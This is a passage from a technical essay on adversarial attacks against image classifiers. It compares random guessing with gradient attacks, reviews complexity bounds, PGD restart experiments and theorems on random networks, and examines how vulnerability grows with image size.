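At r = 1%, random guessing works on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures. For an ImageNet picture, the bound puts the chance of success at no more than about 5 × 10^-4 per try. The normal approximation, which is more accurate here, gives about 5 × 10^-5. The attacker would need around 19,000 forward passes, which take far more computation than one gradient but are fewer than the 150,529 needed to estimate a gradient by finite differences. For a CIFAR-10 picture, three or four tries would usually be enough.

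The difficulty of random guessing rises very quickly after that. At r = 2.3%, guessing on an ImageNet picture is about as hard as guessing a DES key, and at r = 3.4% it is about as hard as guessing a 128-bit key. So the comparison with cryptography applies to moderately fragile models, but not to extremely fragile ones, where the attacker hardly needs the gradient.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reach the same conclusion with l2 distances. They consider an input at distance ε from a flat boundary between two classes and add random noise of size up to δ. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2), which is at most ½exp(−r²d/2), where r = ε/δ. They also construct a case in which typical inputs get closer to the boundary as d grows. In that case, the chance that random noise changes the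 label stays above a fixed level at any dimension.

One experiment gives a rough idea of the r at which real attacks succeed. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly weakened the fast gradient sign method by using the correct sign for only some input values. Correct signs for the 30% of values with the steepest slopes were enough to make networks misclassify about 70% of pictures on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the slopes follow a bell curve, those values account for about 58% of the best gain. So an r of about one half is enough for most pictures at the budgets they used, though a much smaller r might also be enough.

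### How much larger random noise has to be

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, found that a single random perturbation of a d-dimensional input needs an l2 norm about √d times that of the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. For the ImageNet classifiers they tested, this factor is about 400.

A step along the gradient gains its length times the gradient's l2 norm. In a random direction, the same cancellation as before makes the typical gain √d times smaller, so the step has to be √d times longer to gain as much. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) connected adversarial robustness to robustness against random noise for linear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues later extended the result to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small.

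They also studied a mixture of the two, in which the attacker picks m directions at random and then finds the best perturbation that combines only those. The factor falls to √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the perturbation only has to be about 10 times as large as the smallest possible one, which can still be too small to notice. In one demonstration, the attacker could only add faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various positions and sizes. A suitable combination made the classifier label the picture a pineapple without visibly changing it.

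Measurements on four networks matched √(d/m) closely. Across 1,000 pictures per network, the average perturbation was never more than 10% larger than predicted, even when m was a hundredth of d. The factor of 400 for a single random direction is less certain, because the smallest m measured was well above 1. The theorem also requires a flatter boundary as m gets smaller. For one random direction in an ImageNet picture, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least 750,000 times the distance to it, though this condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

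For each picture whose label a gradient attack could change, Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random perturbations with norms up to a fixed multiple of the smallest adversarial perturbation they had found. At a multiple of 10, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 1.4% of ImageNet pictures with one network and 2.5% with another. For CIFAR-10, the figure was about 41% at a multiple of 10, about 2.6% at 5, and about 0.2% at 2.

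This supports the claim that random noise is much weaker, and weaker still on larger inputs. But noise succeeds more often than it would if the boundary were flat. With 2,000 tries and a flat boundary, noise should flip half of the CIFAR-10 pictures at a multiple of about 16 and almost none at 10. The gradient attack may not have found the smallest perturbation, in which case the real multiple was higher than 10. Because the chance of success depends steeply on r, overestimating the smallest distance by 60% would explain most of the gap on CIFAR-10. The few ImageNet pictures that flipped are harder to explain this way, because with a flat boundary noise would need a multiple of over 100 to flip them.

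Curvature is the other likely reason. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 pictures for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. They found 50 such directions per picture, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one to the next. On a normally trained network, people could hardly see even the fiftieth perturbation. If the network were exactly linear, the search would find at most nine directions, because ten classes give only nine independent ways to change which class scores highest. The gradient is therefore one of many damaging directions. Random noise still mostly misses them, because 50 directions are a small part of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

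### From 2^d trials to d, and from d to one

The gradient attacker saves work in two separate ways, and reverse-mode differentiation provides only one of them.

The other comes from the effects adding up, which means the best sign for one value does not depend on the signs of the others, and the attacker can test each value alone. In the simplest version that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe, the attacker starts with any list of signs, flips them one at a time, and keeps each flip that raises the loss. This finds the best of the 2^d lists in d + 1 forward passes, without any calculus.

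This shortcut would fail if the effects of the input values depended strongly on each other. Suppose the loss were the product of two input values, both currently zero. Changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero, so the attacker can't learn from separate tests that raising both together increases it. With two values, the attacker can try all four combinations of signs, but if thousands of values interacted like this, there would be no such shortcut.

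The sign of each slope tells the attacker whether to raise or lower that input value. Reverse-mode differentiation computes all the slopes with one forward and one backward pass, replacing the d + 1 runs.

The login program that reveals correct letters lets an attacker find each letter separately, but no backward pass returns all the letters together. With AES, an attacker can't do either. The effect of flipping one key bit depends on all the other bits, so the bits can't be found separately. A key bit is also either 0 or 1, so there is no slope between them for a backward pass to compute.

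## How many steps are needed, and how far the slope can be trusted

If the loss were exactly linear, an attacker would need only one gradient, because the slopes would be the same for every allowed perturbation. Real losses are curved, so the slopes change as the attacker perturbs the input, and a direction that raises the loss at first may stop raising it before the label changes. The attacker then has to compute a new gradient, and the amount of computation the attack needs depends on how often this happens.

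### The worst case

For functions in general, the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with d, as it does with the length of a key. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves this for someone looking for the lowest point of a function on a cube with sides of length 1. (An attacker wants the highest loss, but turning the function upside down makes the two problems the same.) The searcher can evaluate the function anywhere, and knows that moving a distance r in the l-infinity norm changes its value by at most L₀ × r. To guarantee a value within τ of the lowest one, the searcher needs at least

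(L₀/2τ)^d

evaluations.

In the proof, an opponent answers 0 to every query. Dividing the cube into equal boxes, m along each side, gives m^d boxes. After fewer than m^d queries, at least one box contains no queried point. The function could be 0 outside that box and fall to −L₀/2m at its centre, which is 1/2m from its sides. All the answers fit this function, so the searcher can't rule it out.

With L₀ = 2 and τ = 0.01, there are 100 boxes along each side, so a search in ten dimensions takes 10^20 evaluations. Each additional dimension multiplies that number by 100. At the rate the winners of the 1999 contest tested DES keys, the search would take about 13 years in ten dimensions and 1,300 years in eleven. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the bound is 10^6144 evaluations.

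Nesterov's theorem covers searchers who see only the function's values, but slopes would not help against this opponent, because the function is flat outside the one box. Smooth functions are also hard to search in high dimensions. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites an older theorem by Nemirovski and Yudin that the number of queries grows at least as fast as (1/τ)^(d/s), where s is the order of smoothness, even if the searcher receives every derivative at each point it queries. A smoother function lowers the exponent, but the exponent still grows with d. *Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Schmidt, 2020) adds that for functions with only a limit on their steepness, guessing points at random already achieves the best possible worst-case rate, so simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and other elaborate methods can't beat that rate.

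Neural networks, like the contrived function in Nesterov's proof, are hard to search in the worst case. Katz and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying a network means proving that no input in some region produces a forbidden output, for example that no perturbation within a budget changes the label. This is difficult because each ReLU can be on or off. For any fixed combination, the network is linear and easy to check, but 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 combinations. They built a program that considers both states of a ReLU separately only when it has to. They used it to prove several properties of networks designed for use on aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs, but they warn that the program's worst-case performance must be poor.

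This result limits attackers as well as verifiers. Suppose an attack always found an adversarial example when one existed, and its running time grew only moderately with the size of the network. Anyone could then verify a network quickly by running the attack and seeing whether it failed. So no such attack can exist unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

### What gradient descent guarantees

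Gradient descent lowers a function f by repeatedly stepping against its gradient. An attacker who uses gradient ascent to increase the loss is running gradient descent with f equal to minus the loss.

The standard guarantee assumes that f is L₁-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L₁ times the distance moved, with both changes measured in the l2 norm. At each step the searcher computes the gradient g and moves by −g/L₁. If the slopes stayed the same, f would fall by ‖g‖²/L₁, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's l2 norm. Curvature can take back at most half of that, so f falls by at least ‖g‖²/2L₁. The total fall over T steps can't exceed f₀ − f*, the gap between the starting value and the lowest possible value. Adding up the steps therefore shows that at one of the points visited,

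‖g‖² ≤ 2L₁(f₀ − f*)/T

With L₁ = 1 and a gap of 5, 1,000 steps are enough to reach a point with a gradient norm of at most 0.1. The formula does not contain d. Carmon and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for this class of functions, even with access to all higher derivatives. An attacker with a budget must also move back to the nearest allowed point after any step that leaves the ball. An inequality in Nesterov's lecture gives a similar bound for that case, with the distance actually moved replacing the gradient.

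This seems to be the result required for the third premise, but L₁ or the starting gap may still depend on d. Schmidt warns his students that L₁ might grow with the dimension even though the convergence rate is "dimension-independent".

For example, in a two-class linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, L₁ is a quarter of the sum of the squared weights. If every weight has a size of 0.01, L₁ is 0.077 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3.8 for an ImageNet picture, 49 times as large. With the same starting gap, the bound allows 49 times as many steps. If the weights instead shrink in proportion to 1/√d, L₁ stays the same at any dimension. The starting gap can also grow with dimension, because under an l-infinity budget the best gain adds up contributions from all d values.

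The same example shows how far the bound can exceed the number of steps needed. An attacker needs exactly one step against a linear classifier, however many inputs it has, because the gradient always points in the same direction. Schmidt says that bounds of this kind are often very loose for real machine-learning problems, and that gradient descent usually converges much faster than they suggest.

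The guarantee also covers only reaching a nearly flat point, not fooling the model. Carmon and colleagues note that for arbitrary smooth functions such a point need not be optimal in any sense. It might be a minor peak of the loss where the model still gives the right label. The attacker may even start at a nearly flat point. Under cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score (the number from which the model computes its probability) is that probability minus one. If the model is 99.9999% sure of the right label, this slope is only a millionth in size, so the starting point may already satisfy the bound. An attack can also succeed where the loss is still rising steeply.

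### Any point across the boundary is enough

Nesterov's searcher has to come within τ of the best value anywhere in the cube, while an attacker can stop at any input with a wrong label. With two classes, the label changes when the loss passes 0.69, where the correct class has a probability of 50%. The attacker has no reason to look for the highest loss within the budget, even if it is 20.

Even this easier goal can be as hard as finding the lowest point, because the opponent in Nesterov's proof could hide all the wrongly labelled inputs in a single box. The failure of random guessing shows that damaging perturbations of real pictures also take up an extremely small share of the ball. The attacker needs the slope at the starting point to lead towards them and to stay reliable until the search reaches one.

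Bubeck and colleagues use a lemma to make "long enough" precise. Suppose a network has a single output score, positive for one class and negative for the other. If the score is f and its gradient has length ‖g‖, a linear prediction puts the boundary at distance |f|/‖g‖. According to the lemma, the error in the predicted change in score is at most the predicted change multiplied by the largest relative change in the gradient along the way.

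The slope only has to be roughly right over the distance the attacker travels. Suppose the score is 1.5 and the gradient has a length of 3, so the predicted distance to the boundary is 0.5. An attacker who goes twice as far, a distance of 1, expects the score to fall by 3, to −1.5. If the gradient changes by less than half its length over that distance, the error is less than 1.5, so the score still ends up below zero and the label flips.

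If the gradient changes too much for one step, the attacker can take shorter steps and compute a new gradient after each. The number of gradients needed is roughly the distance to the boundary divided by the distance over which a gradient remains reliable. The input dimension affects this number only by changing one of those distances. A function that is very irregular far from the picture can still be easy to attack if it is nearly linear close to the picture.

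### Does the starting point matter?

A gradient attack could still stop at a minor peak. If peaks differed greatly in height, success would depend on luck, and the attacker might have to restart the search from many different points.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a first-order attack that takes repeated gradient steps and moves back into the allowed ball after each one. Starting from many random points around the same picture, they found many peaks in the loss that were far apart. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss fell and then rose again. But the peaks were about equally high, with no extreme outliers in 100,000 random starts, and the loss stopped rising after a small number of steps.

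So a typical run got about as far as the best of 100,000, and an attacker with time for only one run can expect to do nearly as well. Madry and colleagues took the result as evidence that PGD is a "universal" first-order attack, meaning that other methods using only gradients would do no better. The experiment can't rule out a much higher peak that gradient steps reach from fewer than about one starting point in 100,000. Nesterov's hidden box, turned upside down, is a peak of this kind. Such a peak would be a serious problem for someone trying to certify the model, but it doesn't matter to an attacker who has already found an input the model mislabels.

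In later tests, extra starts helped somewhat. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from them, especially against models trained for robustness. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), one such model had 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack, and raising the number of steps to 100 lowered it only to 57.2%. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then attacked 1,000 of the pictures with 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts. Accuracy fell to 52.9%, though the sample size makes that figure uncertain by a point or two. The drop of about four points took up to 100,000 gradients per picture instead of 100.

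This is compatible with the narrow spread of losses that Madry and colleagues saw. For most pictures, the label is the same at every peak, so another start makes no difference. For a few, the loss at a typical peak is slightly too low to change the label, but a slightly higher peak changes it.

Results on larger pictures are mixed, but none suggests that attackers need anything like an exhaustive search for a good starting point. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) reports attacks on three ImageNet models from 1, 10 and 100 random starts, counting a picture as broken if any start worked. All three models held up well against the extra starts. For vision transformers and for CLIP, a model that connects pictures with text, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random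 starts per input raised the attack's success rate but did not change which type of model was more vulnerable.

### A network where one step is enough

Theorists have used a geometric argument to explain why adversarial examples are so common. If each of two classes covers a fixed share of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to the boundary between them. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that this does not explain why such simple methods find the examples. Proofs about random networks address that question directly, because they concern a step along the gradient.

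Bubeck and colleagues analyse a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and one output, whose sign is the label. They draw each hidden weight at random with variance 1/d, so each unit's weight vector has length about 1. Each unit applies an activation function, such as a ReLU, to its weighted sum. The output is the sum of the results, each given a random sign, divided by √k. The input has length √d, so its values have a typical size of 1. Whether one step works depends on three quantities.

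- **The output is of order 1.** It is a sum of k random terms, which mostly cancel, leaving something of order √k. Dividing by √k gives a number of order 1.
- **The gradient's length is also of order 1**, by similar reasoning.
- **The curvature is of order 1/√d**, ignoring logarithms. This is the rate at which the gradient changes in the most curved direction, if the activation function is smooth. In a direction chosen in advance it is even smaller, about 1/d, because each unit's weights are spread over all d inputs and the unit barely responds to any one direction.

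The output has a magnitude of about 1 and changes by about 1 per unit of distance along the gradient, so a step of length about 1 flips the output's sign. Over that step, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d of its length, where d is the input dimension, so the linear prediction is nearly exact. It becomes more accurate as d grows.

ReLU networks have kinks instead of smooth curvature. As the input moves, some units switch on or off, and each switch changes the gradient slightly. For a very wide network, one can estimate the total change from the angle by which the step turns the input, which is about 1/√d radians. Since the weights point in random directions, about 1/(π√d) of the units switch, or 0.6% at CIFAR-10 size and 0.08% at ImageNet size. About half of the units are on, and because units have random signs, the squared length of the combined gradient of a group of units is proportional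 to the number of units in the group. The gradient therefore changes by about √(0.0057/0.5), or 11%, at CIFAR-10 size and by about 4% at ImageNet size.

| | CIFAR-10 size (d = 3,072) | ImageNet size (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 55 | 388 |
| Length of the step that flips the sign | about 1 | about 1 |
| Change in the gradient, smooth activation | about 2% | about 0.3% |
| Change in the gradient, ReLU | about 11% | about 4% |

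These figures ignore constants and logarithms, but all are far below the 50% at which a double-length step could fail. The step is also small compared with the input. At ImageNet size, the step has length 1 and the input has length 388, which corresponds to changing each value by about a quarter of a percent of its typical size.

### Conditions on the network

With a smooth activation function, the proof requires the number of hidden units, k, to be far below exponential in the input dimension, d. With ReLUs, the theorem by Bubeck and colleagues bounds k from below as well as above. It requires k to be at least a constant times d log²d, and log⁴k to be at most another constant times d/log d.

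The ReLU conditions are useful only when d is enormous. If the unspecified constants were all 1, a network for CIFAR-10 pictures would need at least 198,000 units and at most about 80. For ImageNet pictures the lower limit would be 21 million and the upper limit 40,000, so no network would qualify for either dataset. Bubeck and colleagues say a modified proof would raise the upper limit a great deal. The theorem still shows how the attack behaves as d grows, but experiments give better evidence at practical sizes.

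In those experiments, Bubeck and colleagues created 100 random networks of each size and tried 100 random inputs on each. They searched along the gradient at the input for the shortest step that changed the sign of the output. The step length and gradient size both stayed roughly constant as d and k increased. In networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, a step along the gradient changed the sign for every input. Networks with up to six hidden layers also reached 100%, though deeper ones needed more input dimensions and wider layers.

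*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the theorem to any fixed number of layers. The perturbation is again about 1/√d of the input's length, but the constant factor can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The narrowest layer must be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and that power rises with depth. Any network whose layer widths are polynomials of one another meets this condition.

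Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network computes a nearly constant function, so an attacker has no boundary to cross. They don't know how quickly the sensitivity declines between these two cases.

Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width, requiring only that width increase along with d, and their theorem allows a very general class of activation functions. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is almost linear throughout a ball around the input. Montanari and Wu need this only along the gradient, the direction in which the attacker moves, so the function can curve strongly in other directions without affecting the attack. In their most general theorem, they prove that the chance of success approaches 1 as the network grows, but they don't show how fast. They give explicit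 probabilities for activation functions with limited steepness.

### Networks after training

All of these theorems concern random weights, like those of a network before training. The proofs don't guarantee that the network stays nearly linear after training, and Bartlett and colleagues list whether it does as an open question.

Montanari and Wu cite a partial answer from 2022. Vardi and colleagues showed that two-layer ReLU networks trained to classify every training example correctly are vulnerable to small perturbations if the number of training examples is at most about √d. That limit is about 55 images at CIFAR-10 size and 388 at ImageNet size, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet has more than a million.

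The fast gradient sign method often fools ordinarily trained networks with a single step. This suggests that the networks stay linear enough within the budget for the starting gradient to remain useful, because one step could not succeed so often if the gradient changed completely. But the budgets in those tests were fairly large, and the result doesn't show whether one step reaches the nearest boundary or just one of many.

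Training a network on examples from a one-step attack can destroy the linearity. The network becomes more resistant to that attack, but according to Bubeck and colleagues, Madry and colleagues showed that these networks can still be fooled by attacks that take several steps. Damaging perturbations still existed within the budget, but one step along the gradient at the original picture no longer reached them. Bubeck and colleagues say that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge, and they connect it with gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples.

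The number of steps needed therefore depends on how the network was trained, and no fixed number, such as one or ten, holds for all networks. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* mentions that some defended models "completely break" under an attack with 100 steps, although its own model lost only 0.2 points. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found that, for one defence that adds randomness inside the network, increasing the attack from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy only marginally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

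Each gradient takes as much computation as two or three forward passes, so 100 steps take the equivalent of 200 to 300 forward passes, and 1,000 steps take 2,000 to 3,000. For an ImageNet picture, even 1,000 steps need only about 2% of the 150,529 forward passes that finite differences would use to compute a single gradient.

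## What happens as images get larger

Increasing an image's size could affect whether a damaging perturbation exists, how large it must be, and how many gradients an attacker needs to find it. This differs from adding bits to an encryption key, which affects only the search, because the right key always exists and has no size. Research on images mostly concerns existence and size. It suggests that larger images are usually easier to damage with small changes to each pixel value, though not under every kind of training. There is much less evidence on the number of gradients.

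### One unit with more inputs

If weights kept the same average size at every d, an attack would change the output of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit by an amount proportional to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked out how much more slowly this change grows with the weights engineers actually use. Before training, the weights are usually random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs (1/d in the simplest case). With this variance, if the input values have a typical size of 1, so does the unit's output, however many inputs it has.

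For weights that follow a bell curve, a variance of 1/d means an average size of about 0.8/√d. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the right direction therefore changes the output by

ε × d × 0.8/√d = 0.8ε√d

With an ε of 0.01, the output changes by 0.44 at CIFAR-10 size and by 3.1 at ImageNet size. These changes are enough to flip the output's sign for about a third of inputs at CIFAR-10 size and for nearly all at ImageNet size. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and the output changes 7 times as much. If the weights stayed the same size as the input grew, it would change 49 times as much.

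Larger images are more vulnerable to a fixed change per input value, but not to a perturbation of fixed l2 length. To change the output by 1, the attacker has to change each value by 2.3% of its typical size in a CIFAR-10-sized image, but only by 0.32% in an ImageNet-sized one. The l2 length of the perturbation is 1.25 in both cases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prefer to fix the change per value because this keeps the ratio between the image and the perturbation constant, and they think the eye responds to that ratio.

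### Deep networks before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds for deep ReLU networks built from dense and convolutional layers, whatever their depth and width. Each slope shrinks as 1/√d, so the gradient's l1 norm grows as √d while its l2 norm stays the same. With a fixed change per value, the first-order estimate of the damage grows as √d, whichever lp norm limits the attacker.

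The proof adds up the contributions of every path from an input value to a class score. Each path contributes the product of its weights to the slope. With d inputs and one hidden layer of k units, each input value has k such paths. Each path adds 1/d × 1/k to the average squared slope, so the total is 1/d. A deeper network has more paths, but each contributes less, and the total is still 1/d.

The theorem assumes that:

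- the weights are random with an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated;
- each ReLU is off half the time, regardless of the weights;
- every input value is connected to the output in the same way.

The usual starting weights satisfy the theorem's conditions on weights, and its ReLU condition holds to a good approximation. Training breaks these assumptions, and the theorem doesn't cover networks with connections that skip layers. Starting with smaller weights is not a practical remedy, because the signal in a deep network would fade before reaching the output.

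Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their average, is an exception. Its weights are smaller than the random ones, so it reduces the gradient. According to the theory, a network that shrinks the image only by averaging would have gradients so small that the damage no longer grows with d. In trained CIFAR-10 networks, average pooling improved robustness more than other ways of shrinking the image, but by less than predicted.

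### The same photographs at four sizes

To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. This multiplies the number of values by up to 64 without adding any information. They trained a separate network for each size. All the networks had the same number of weights, and their filters covered the same part of the picture at every size. The attacker could change each value by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

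After ordinary training, the gradient's l1 norm still grew in proportion to √d on test images, but it became independent of image size on the training images. The networks were also more vulnerable on larger test images, although their accuracy on unaltered images was the same at all four sizes.

Training on PGD perturbations made vulnerability depend less on image size. With stronger perturbations, the dependence eventually disappeared, at about the point where accuracy on unperturbed images began to fall. For a given accuracy, networks at all four image sizes could reach about the same vulnerability.

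In a second experiment, on about 80,000 ImageNet images in 12 merged classes, PGD training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at the original 256 pixels than on shrunken copies, so shrinking images before classifying them is not a good general defence.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) objected in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that these networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance across a batch of examples. They enlarged MNIST digits and trained small networks with and without batch normalisation. They also tried weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. This table gives the networks' accuracy after an attack of 100 gradient steps.

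| Pixels per side | Neither | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation made the networks much more vulnerable at every size. But accuracy also fell with size in networks with neither batch normalisation nor weight decay, so batch normalisation can't fully explain the trend. Weight decay almost removed the trend, with or without batch normalisation, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points in the networks without batch normalisation. Galloway and colleagues conclude that input dimension and vulnerability are not inherently related. That is a broad conclusion to draw from enlarged digits, and for these networks the weight-decay comparison covers only two sizes. It does agree with the PGD result that the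 right training can stop extra values from doing harm when they carry no new information.

### Photographs with real detail

Copying pixels is an artificial way to enlarge an image, because a higher-resolution photograph normally shows more detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The three datasets were photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures classified by which of ten image generators made them (ResynthDB). For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures in four ways (without any defense, on adversarial examples, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoiser), for a total of 192 networks.

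The table shows the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool the most robust network at each image size on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Values are scaled from 0 to 1. The l2 length of the change is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of values.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Reduction | l2 length, 64 pixels | l2 length, 400 pixels |
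|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 5.6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000033 | 22 times | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The larger images clearly needed less change per value. On VegSeed, the typical change fell from 2.6% of the range to 0.7%. But the number of values rose 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, while the mean squared change fell by a smaller factor, so the total l2 length increased by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. If the l2 length had stayed constant, as in the one-unit example, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold.

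The VegSeed and ResynthDB rows each compare two different architectures, because the most robust network at 64 pixels wasn't the most robust at 400. The Food-30 row uses the same architecture at both sizes, a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, and shows the smallest reduction. Some individual models did much worse. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the mean squared change fell about 130-fold, so even the l2 length shrank by nearly half.

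An attacker who wants one particular wrong label needs a perturbation only modestly larger than one who accepts any wrong label. At 400 pixels, the mean squared change, averaged over target classes, had to be 2.3 to 3.9 times as large, which makes the perturbation about 1.5 to 2 times as long. This ratio was smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 on VegSeed and Food-30, and slightly larger on ResynthDB.

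### When only the attacker's picture grows

One of the four architectures resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it with CLIP, so the network always received 150,528 values, whether the attacker was changing a 64-pixel picture or a 400-pixel one. For the ordinarily trained CLIP models, the mean squared change still fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB as the pictures got larger. A larger input layer can't explain this drop. The larger pictures contained more detail, and the attacker could make finer changes.

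*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) separates these two possibilities. It tested detectors that flag pictures unlike those in the training data, using CIFAR pictures enlarged to the size a vision transformer needs. The attacker changed either the original 32×32 picture or the enlarged one. The small pictures were harder to attack, even though the content and the network were the same.

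This is expected under an l-infinity budget. Enlarging a perturbation by linear interpolation never increases the largest change to any pixel value, so an attacker working at full resolution can reproduce any low-resolution attack and has many others to choose from.

Higher resolution can also help the defender, because a model usually recognises a sharper picture more reliably. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested models trained on adversarial examples at 192 to 384 pixels per side. They were most robust to l-infinity attacks at 256 or 288 pixels, above their training resolution. The gains were marginal under an l2 budget that allowed the same change per pixel at every size.

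*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) compared ImageNet images at 56, 112 and 224 pixels. With defences that clean up the input, larger images were more robust to small perturbations, but their accuracy fell faster as the perturbation budget grew. Overall, robustness per value usually gets worse as images get larger, but there are exceptions.

### Proofs that damaging points exist

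The geometric explanation for adversarial examples relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that isn't very small.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with the task of telling which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. One ReLU network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but gradient steps along the inner sphere led from random points to misclassified points an average of 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

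They proved that this happens with any model that makes some mistakes. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

z/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For 99% accuracy, z is 2.33. The distance is then about 0.10 in 500 dimensions, 0.042 at CIFAR-10 size and 0.006 at ImageNet size.

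This is because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a typical size of only 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, wherever one draws it. Errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around a pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the sphere's surface reaches almost to the equator, so nearly every point is close to it. The scaling matches the one-unit example. If the sphere has radius √n, so that each coordinate has a typical size of 1, the distance from the equator to the cap is 2.33 in any dimension.

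This theorem doesn't constrain a model with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a model, a simple network suited to spheres that learned a perfect boundary when given enough training data. With only a million training points, the network still made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that includes perfect classifiers. Their inputs fill a cube, with each value between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class, where 1 would mean an even spread over the cube. A random member of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

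1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

This formula includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. An ε of 10 corresponds to an average change of 2.6% per value at ImageNet size. The factor multiplying U is then about 10^-138, so almost every point is vulnerable unless U is enormous.

Neither theorem covers how much computation it takes to find these points, which is the gap Montanari and Wu pointed out in the geometric argument. Gilmer and colleagues searched for errors using up to 1,000 gradient steps, which did not guarantee that they would find the closest error.

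### Why the bounds become empty for photographs

For real pictures, U is enormous. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so pictures of one class occupy a tiny part of the cube. If the class fits into a region with volume V, its highest density is at least 1/V.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated V for each class by fitting a box around at least 30,000 pictures, most of them flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred originals. They wrote the volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of values in each picture. For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96, which gives a volume of about 10^-34,900 at the larger size.

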